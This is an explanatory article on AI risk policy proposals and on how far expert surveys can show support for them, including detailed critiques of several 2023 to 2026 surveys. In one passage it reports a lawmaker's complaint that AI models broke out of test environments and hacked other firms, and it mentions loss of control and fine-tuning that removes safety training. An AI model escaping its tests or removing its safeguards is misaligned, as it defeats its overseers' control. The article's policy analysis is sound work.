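# Policy recommendations for AI risk and how far experts support them

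## What is being proposed, and what counts as expert support?

AI risk policy consists of the laws, standards, public spending and private precautions meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the debate in 2026 concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents that plan and carry out many steps toward a goal with little supervision.

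Any definition of frontier AI becomes outdated as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, defines it by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. Lawmakers have less freedom to omit a threshold, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, covered any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

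### The risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary accidents and loss of control, which call for rather different policies, so it helps to treat them separately and count four kinds of risk.

Misuse is harm that somebody intends. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that can help both attackers and defenders. The evidence on biological weapons is less conclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build such a weapon, though the tests did not establish that the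 models would help.

Accidents happen when an AI system fails even though nobody intends harm, for example by inventing a fact, writing flawed code or giving bad advice. Agents make these failures more serious because they may act before a person notices the mistake.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. In November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other firms, in a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An escape that engineers can contain still falls far short of loss of control.

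Wide adoption of AI could harm jobs and institutions even without criminal use or malfunctions. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the job losses, while others expect lower employment and wages. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had weakened in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Specialists also worry that institutions could be harmed by false information and by the concentration of power among those who own the strongest systems.

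The evidence for these risks is uneven. Qiao and colleagues judge that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause harm, that effects on employment and education are building slowly, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench a useless rule if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

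"Catastrophic risk", the chance of very large harm, has no agreed threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) count harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. They asked 272 specialists about 24 risks, and for 18 of them the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and estimates from such tournaments for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Comparing these percentages without their thresholds makes the disagreement look much larger than it is.

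### From disclosure to prohibition

The proposals that bind developers form a rough ladder, from telling the public what a company does to forbidding it outright.

Disclosure laws are the least restrictive proposals, since a company may still build and release what it likes. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and Illinois lawmakers have since passed their own transparency bill, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Yet fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

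Other proposals involve testing and audits. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer checks its models or practices. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to undergo an annual independent audit. Much depends on who sets the standards a developer must meet. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations sent the Senate a letter asking for mandatory audits against standards written by the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

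Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it occurs. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and create a federal ground for suing the companies that develop or deploy them (law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). Liability's place on the ladder is debatable because it doesn't block any release, but the prospect of ruinous damages could restrain a company more than any audit.

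Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's approval to train or release a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This matters because a government with only an emergency power has to notice a dangerous model and act to stop it, whereas a licence requirement makes the developer wait until officials are satisfied.

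Pacing is a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances, without stopping it. The main worry behind it is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems and could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to check it. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower pace so that risk prevention could catch up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. People who favour "slowing AI" may therefore oppose stopping it, and a survey question that doesn't distinguish the two will miscount them.

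The strictest proposals are prohibitions, or red lines, which forbid a use or capability by law whatever its benefits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from CSIS, lists social scoring among the uses that European lawmakers deemed unacceptable. The ban restricts how people use AI but leaves developers free to build more capable models. Pacing measures can also amount to prohibitions. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act's pacing power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

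Bills usually combine measures of differing strictness. The SAFE AI Act includes published safety frameworks, incident reports, government evaluators inside companies, liability, a power to block releases and limits on the pace of development. An expert who endorses it may care about only one of these and merely tolerate the rest. As of 4 December 2026, it was one of three serious frontier AI bills pending in Congress.

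### Measures that restrict nobody

Some proposals, most plainly research funding, cost money but place no requirements on developers. Besides its disclosure rules, SB 53 sets up a public computing cluster, which would give researchers outside the big companies computers to work on. Wiener's office presents the cluster as support for innovation in general, so safety researchers are only some of its likely users. Despite its title, the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* also partly belongs in this group, because it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed it, according to Representative George Whitesides's office. Their signatures show support for developing these tools, but not when they think the tools should be used.

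Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm from AI that companies have already released. For example, a hospital is resilient if it can keep treating patients using paper records when a cyberattack takes down its network. Bengio and colleagues argue for resilience on the grounds that safeguards will sometimes fail. Resilience matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them.

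Personal preparation applies the same idea to households. For example, a family might agree on a secret word so that a caller using a cloned voice cannot pass for a daughter in trouble.

### Four claims that people run together

"Experts support this" can mean any of four things:

1. Experts think the risk is serious.
2. Experts favour the measure.
3. Experts expect the measure to work.
4. Evidence from practice shows that the measure works.

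Suppose a pollster asks 100 fraud specialists about the risk from cloned voices and about a rule requiring every voice generator to put an inaudible watermark in its output. Ninety call the risk serious and 70 favour the rule, but only 30 expect it to cut fraud much, since criminals can download a generator and strip the watermark out. The other 40 supporters think the rule is cheap and might help the police. One country then adopts the rule, and over two years fraud falls no faster there than in a neighbouring country. These four results are compatible. A campaigner who says that "90% of experts back watermarks" is reporting the share who call the risk serious as the share who favour the rule, which is 70%. Even the correct figure would leave out that most of the specialists doubted the rule would cut fraud much, and that fraud fell no faster where it applied. If the rule had halved fraud,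 the doubters would have been wrong even though they were the majority.

Politicians often treat expert concern about AI risk as expert support for a particular policy. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff reported that experts and executives had clearly warned that frontier AI seriously threatens safety and society, and he urged Congress to heed them. A few paragraphs later, he described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions and called for a law to require them. Alarm about the risk doesn't show how many experts want these monitors, let alone what the monitors would catch, though they may well be a good idea.

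Experts can also take a risk seriously and want something else done first. In *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, Brookings advised policymakers to understand the existential threat but spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks.

Researchers can make this slide themselves. Saeri and colleagues had their panel estimate each risk twice, once under business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12%. This does not amount to the third claim, because the panel never saw a list of measures. Each person therefore imagined a different package, and a package that is cost-effective by definition can hardly fail to help. The researchers acknowledge the first problem and state that they did not ask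 which mitigations would work, yet their conclusion calls for regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. The panel did assign the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but this does not show what the panel thought they should do.

Documents that experts write or sign together need the same care. A consensus statement shows who agrees, but not how many disagree. Bengio and colleagues expressly recommend no policy, so their report cannot be cited as an endorsement of licensing or a pause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out principles for lawmakers, among them that targeted interventions should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks, but a reader could accept that principle and still oppose every bill described above.

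### Who the experts are

Who counts as an expert depends on the survey. Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. In a 2024 survey summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Pew Research Center counted as experts people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work related to AI.

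These are different groups of people. Among Pew's experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk probably lean towards worry, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The questions differed too, so the results do not contradict each other, and "AI experts are optimistic" and "AI experts fear catastrophe" can both be fair headlines. Surveys also miss the people who do not respond. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and non-response bias is the error that arises when their opinions differ from those of the people who do not answer.

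Machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge what a model can do, whether a test would catch a dangerous ability, and whether a determined user could get around a safeguard. Their training does little to help them judge whether an inspection agency could hire enough staff.

Company staff are often machine-learning researchers, and they see unreleased models and internal incidents that outside experts do not. ARI and its co-signatories accuse the companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents. If the accusation is true, outside experts are working from partial evidence and the insiders' testimony is more useful. But insiders also have salaries and often shares at stake, and a rule that burdens their employer may burden a smaller rival more.

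Governance scholars study law, regulation and institutions. They can say who would enforce a rule, how a company might get around it, and what happened when aviation or medicine adopted a similar rule. Security officials know what attackers can already do without AI, which is the baseline for judging what AI adds. Much of their evidence is secret, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

Forecasters count as experts because of their record of accurate predictions, whatever the subject. They are well suited to estimating probabilities, including the probability that a measure will work, if the question is precise enough to score. Saeri and colleagues chose subject specialists instead because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. Specialists may be less well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match what then happens less closely. They often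 give extreme outcomes much higher odds than the best forecasters do.

Economists can estimate effects on jobs and wages, what a measure would cost, and how companies would respond to its incentives. Machine-learning researchers who predict mass unemployment are outside their field, at least when they infer whom firms will employ from what AI can do. Economists, in turn, have to rely on others to predict what the next model will be able to do.

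## How is expert opinion measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Researchers can gauge expert opinion through a sample survey, a Delphi study, a signed statement, or a report that specialists write together. Only the sample survey is designed to estimate what share of a profession holds a view.

### Surveys, panels, signatures and joint reports

A sample survey starts from a list of the people whose opinion matters, such as everyone who published at a certain conference. The pollster invites all of them, or a random selection, to answer the same questions. If the selection is random and nearly everyone replies, the likely error is easy to calculate. With 1,000 replies, a result of 50% will usually be within about three percentage points of the truth. Surveys of AI specialists rarely get replies from nearly everyone, and some have no list because the organisers invite people they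 know.

The repeated rounds of a Delphi study give people time to think and expose them to arguments they had missed. If their estimates converge, it is hard to tell whether the arguments persuaded them or whether they drifted towards the middle because it felt safer. A Delphi result shows what one panel thinks after reflection. The study of 272 specialists by Saeri and colleagues can therefore show how well-informed people compare 24 risks, but not what percentage of all AI researchers would agree.

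Signing a public statement, by contrast, puts a person's reputation at stake, so a signature is good evidence of what that person believes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement showed that leading people within the field, as well as outsiders, were worried about extinction.

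The number of people who sign a statement doesn't show what share of experts agree with it. Five hundred signatures could come from a field of 600 people or one of 60,000. The one-sentence statement also names no policy, so signing it doesn't show support for a specific one such as licensing. One person could sign in the hope of more research funding and another in the hope of a ban.

A jointly written report also doesn't show what share of experts support a policy. Its text has to be acceptable to a large group of contributors, so it tends to describe the evidence, and the disputes about it, carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is therefore a good place to learn what researchers know about a risk or a safeguard, but it recommends no policies.

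### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was probably the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people. The answers date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, so they show what the field thought three years ago. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025.

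Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 18,459 of those addresses did not bounce, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. This is low in absolute terms but ordinary for the method. The paper cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% overall, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

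In a pilot, the survey's organisers offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress, which made it harder for people to opt in or out because of their views on risk. Recipients could still have guessed more about the subject, since the emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers.

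The team kept the questionnaire short by showing each person a random subset of the questions, so most results rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers. One question about extinction, for example, had 655, which gives a margin of error from chance alone of about four percentage points either way.

The survey is also mostly about forecasts. It includes respondents' views on how much to prioritise safety research and how fast AI should progress (discussed in later sections), but not on audits, licences or any particular law.

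### What a 15% response rate can hide

Suppose a share r of the people invited answer a survey, and a share p of those who answer agree with a proposal. The people who have said that they agree then make up r × p of everyone invited. The other 1 − r have said nothing. If none of them agree, the true share among everyone invited is rp. If all of them agree, it is rp + (1 − r). So:

rp ≤ true share ≤ rp + (1 − r)

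If a survey invites 1,000 people and 15% respond, as in the AI Impacts survey, 150 people answer. If 70% of them agree with a statement, that is 105 people. The views of the other 850 are unknown, so the share of everyone invited who agrees could be anywhere from 10.5%, if none of the 850 agree, to 95.5%, if all of them do.

The range is 85 points wide because 85% of the people invited did not reply, and sending more invitations would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. With 2,778 randomly chosen respondents, that error would be less than two points on a result of 70%, so almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the other people would have answered.

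Both ends of the range are very unlikely, though. The true share would be 10.5% only if all 850 people who didn't respond disagreed, even though 70% of those who did respond agreed. Researchers fail to answer surveys for many reasons, such as a deadline or a spam filter, and most of these have little to do with their opinions about AI.

A more useful approach is to work out how different non-respondents would have to be to change the conclusion. If a share q of them agree, the true share is rp + (1 − r)q. In the example, the majority disappears only if q is below about 46%, some 24 points lower than among respondents. If non-respondents were 10 points less favourable, at 60%, the true share would be 61.5%, and "most researchers agree" would still be correct. A much smaller difference would overturn a result of 55%.

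A higher response rate narrows the range directly. Without one, researchers need evidence about the people who didn't respond. They can follow up with a small random sample of nonrespondents until most reply. They can also check whether people who answered only after several reminders differ from those who answered at once, since late respondents are probably more like nonrespondents.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited.

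These gaps seem to matter little for most questions, because the missing groups mostly seemed to hold similar views. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of either group. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task about 11 years sooner than the rest did, so the regional mix does affect the forecasts somewhat.

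The comparison can miss differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents. Two researchers of the same age, in the same country and with similar jobs can disagree completely about whether extinction is a sensible topic, and one of them may delete the invitation for that reason. The team replies that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a cause to promote can't have dominated the sample. That is a fair point, but there is no matching figure for non-respondents, and sceptics may still have stayed away.

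### Did the questions prompt alarm?

At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich complained that many of the questions came from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster. It is unclear how many others reacted the same way. Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything, though some may just have been busy.

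Dietterich objected, among other things, that some questions told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts this assumption, and it could inflate the estimates of disaster. The results suggest that it didn't. With the assumption, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The team also put three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment to separate groups without the assumption, and the share giving at least a 10% chance was between 41% and 51%.

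Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. This criticism is harder to answer because, although one question named loss of control as the cause, none described the steps, and respondents did not have to justify their numbers. Two people who both wrote "5%" may have had quite different events in mind, and a policymaker choosing between, say, biosecurity and limits on autonomous agents would need to know which events they meant.

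Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to respond. Citation figures support this, but the effect on the results looks small. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Time in the field made more difference, with the share falling to 48% among those with 20 years or more. The missing conferences may matter more, because their authors specialise in harms that AI already causes and might have ranked the risks differently.

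Other critics pointed to the funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and AI Impacts has had support from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, that the beliefs of the AI Impacts staff vary more than people think, and that Grace had written a detailed case against expecting extinction.

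Funders can influence which questions researchers ask, though they do not supply the answers, and a questionnaire with several questions on extinction will produce headlines about extinction. Still, the questions do not seem to have frightened the respondents. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

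### When wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more remote, but the researchers say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

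The format of the answer can matter even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, asked members of the public to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. When they had to give a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they had to give odds, and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, may be less affected by the format. Even so, a median of 5% is better read as "small but worth worrying about" than as a measurement.

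The institute later had a dispute over the wording of its own survey. In November 2025 it published results from a standing panel of experts, who had considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. A critic objected that people who expected less than this had no option to choose, and that the label "slow" implied such progress was the least anyone should expect. One of the researchers replied that the panel had to pick the *best match*, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

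The second objection led to a correction. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario matched reality best, not how probable each scenario was. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute had presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

These are different quantities. An expert might see a 51% chance of a leap so obvious that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress. That expert could answer 100%, the most likely share of the panel, or 51%, the average of the two possibilities. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which the expert meant. The researcher at first defended the wording, but by early December the institute had changed it. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

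### The 93% of security experts who want regulation

Questions about policy have the same problems, and a 2026 survey shows how a result can change between the questionnaire and the headline. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 security practitioners in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That group was behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and a 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

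Of the 111 respondents, 87% work or have worked for the government, and the median length of service in that group is ten years. Respondents answered more than 70 questions for a fee of $150. Most answered online, and 16 answered in an interview.

The organisers sent 350 invitations, so the response rate was about 32%, twice that of the AI Impacts survey. The sample is nevertheless weaker, because AI Impacts started from a list of everyone who had published at certain venues, whereas this team invited professional contacts and people whom participants suggested. Even a 100% response rate would only have shown what those 350 people thought. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. Inviting more of the same contacts would only measure their leanings more precisely, although the foreword presents the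 number of respondents as a protection against bias. Every respondent also saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the ones near the top.

Geller (2026), in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*, called the report a high-quality snapshot of the fears and expectations behind AI policy conversations. That is reasonable if it refers to conversations among people already engaged with AI policy, as 93% of the respondents were, but it would overstate how well the report represents security officials in general.

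In *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей*, Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT that 85% of national security experts demand oversight of AI before companies deploy their models, and that 93% favour regulation. Both figures are weaker evidence than this suggests, because they come from an optional set of questions on cybersecurity that only 42 of the survey's 111 respondents answered.

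The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page makes this mistake easy to make, because it gives both figures under the heading of cybersecurity but omits the number of people who answered. The page also contains an error similar to the one about the expert panel. It states that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but in the full report 33% is the median *probability* that respondents gave to this event.

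The 85% figure probably leaves out a few of the 42 people who skipped the question, since no whole number out of 42 comes to 85%; 34 out of 40 would fit. Those counted in the 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach certain capabilities in cyberspace, but the headline reported this as oversight before deployment. The two rules differ because a government could set up an oversight body before AI systems reach those capabilities and still let companies release models without asking it first.

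The 93% corresponds to 39 of 42 people. If they were a random sample of a much larger group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true shares reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about 81% to 98%. Chance alone would therefore not threaten the conclusion that a large majority of that group favours some rule. But the 42 volunteered from a sample that was itself not random, and the interval accounts for neither kind of selection, so it is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. It is also unclear how specialised the 42 were. The report describes them as mostly cybersecurity experts, yet only 16% of the survey's participants, about 18 people, named cybersecurity as an area of expertise.

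Nor did anyone ask the 42 whether they wanted AI to be regulated. The question was which regulatory approach would be most effective against AI cyber risks, and the 93% is the sum of three different answers. If all 42 replied, the numbers were as follows:

| Most effective approach to AI cyber risks | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum rules plus rules for each sector | 36% | 15 |
| Standards for each sector | 31% | 13 |
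| Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 26% | 11 |
| Any other answer | 7% | 3 |

The survey had so few respondents that the order of the first three options means little. Two people changing their minds would be enough to reverse the first two, and only 11 people supported mandatory federal rules for every sector. The choice between the first two matters a great deal to companies, because sector standards might set different rules for a bank and a water utility using the same AI system, while a federal requirement would bind both.

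## Should developers have to test their models and open them to outside checks?

The largest AI companies already test new models for dangerous abilities, and some let outsiders test them too. The proposal would make both kinds of testing mandatory, so that a company can't drop them when a rival is about to launch. In its basic form, the proposal would still let the company decide whether to release the model, so it is milder than licensing.

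### What a company would have to do

A company planning to train a model far more capable than its last one would first forecast what the model will likely be able to do, and check whether its own security and safeguards would be good enough. Doing this before training makes sense because thieves can steal a finished model, and employees can misuse it, even if the company never releases it.

After training, the company would run dangerous-capability evaluations. In a typical cybersecurity test, the model has to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. Testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version, to find the limits of what the model can do. The company would also commission red-teaming, in which people attack the model as a hostile user would. Outside red teams have no stake in the launch date and may know tricks that the company's own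 staff don't. The company would use the results in a second risk assessment before deciding whether to release the model.

A third-party audit adds an outsider's judgement of whether the model is safe (a model audit) or whether the company is run safely (a governance audit). A governance audit might cover, for example, whether a product manager can overrule the safety team. Model auditors need more access than a customer has. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors who can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. This access is useful because attackers who can fine-tune a model can often remove its safety training.

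The remaining duties give outsiders information about developers. In a published safety framework, a company states in advance which test results would make it add safeguards or delay a release, so outsiders can later check whether it did. In incident reports, it tells a government about harm and near misses. Whistleblower protection lets employees report what the company left out, without losing their jobs or breaking an agreement never to criticise their employer.

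These duties work better together. Without an audit, the public has only the company's word that it followed its framework. But an auditor sees mostly what the company chooses to show, and an employee may be the only person who can say what was left out.

### What specialists endorsed in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists about 50 safety practices in April and May 2023. They invited 92 people from universities, think tanks, nonprofits and "AGI labs", their term for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of those invited, 51 (55%) responded.

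Seven practices won the agreement of 98% of respondents:

- risk assessment before release
- dangerous-capability evaluations
- third-party model audits
- red-teaming
- safety restrictions on how customers use a model
- monitoring of models in use
- internal review of research before publication

Here, 98% means about 50 people, which is more than half of the 92 invited. Even if everyone who didn't respond had objected, most of those invited would still have been in favour. Few surveys of AI specialists support a similar conclusion.

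Respondents scored each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The averages show where the enthusiasm faded:

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.9 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.7 |
| Risk assessment before training | 1.6 |
| Third-party governance audits | 1.3 |
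| Treating internal use of a model like a public release | 1.0 |
| Telling a public authority before release | 0.9 |
| Letting other labs scrutinise a model | 0.7 |
| Avoiding sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Telling other labs before release | 0.4 |

Only the last of these lacked majority support. About 42% of respondents agreed with it, and most of the rest were neutral or said they didn't know. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at only 16%.

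Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents agreed so readily because the statements were abstract. "Third-party model audits" could mean a two-day visit or six months with full access to the model, which would cost a company very different amounts. The statements were also about what labs *should do*. A respondent could think that every lab should commission an audit and still oppose a law requiring one, so the 98% agreement shows support for the practice and only indirectly for regulation.

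The sample leaned the same way, because the researchers chose people with a record in AI safety and governance. They acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. They suggest that later studies should add safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, who have experience of audits and might have rated them less highly.

The 25 respondents from AGI labs had a higher average score across all the practices (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). Lab staff gave less support than academics to telling a public authority before a release (0.5 against 1.5), but there were only 13 academics, so this gap could be due to chance.

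Nobody seems to have put the same 50 statements to a new group since. The nearest thing is the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, who invited 303 specialists and heard from 76, or 25%. It asked a different question, namely whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, biological and similar weapons, and discrimination. The share who agreed depended on the risk:

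| Measure | Share who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |

Almost two-thirds also put audits among the ten measures they would combine. These figures are lower than 98%, but that doesn't mean support fell after 2023, since it is easier to approve of a practice than to predict that it will work.

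Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator oversaw it. These assumptions favour audits, because most doubts about audits concern how they are carried out. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and the lead researcher works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The survey is decent evidence that specialists outside the companies think good audits would help.

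### What has become law or commitment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require it to use any. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company largely decides what the framework contains.

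New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union goes further on testing. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them in red-team exercises, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies may do the testing themselves. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for outside evaluators unless a company can't find qualified ones.

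The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an outside auditor, which the American laws omit, but it is a promise rather than a law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

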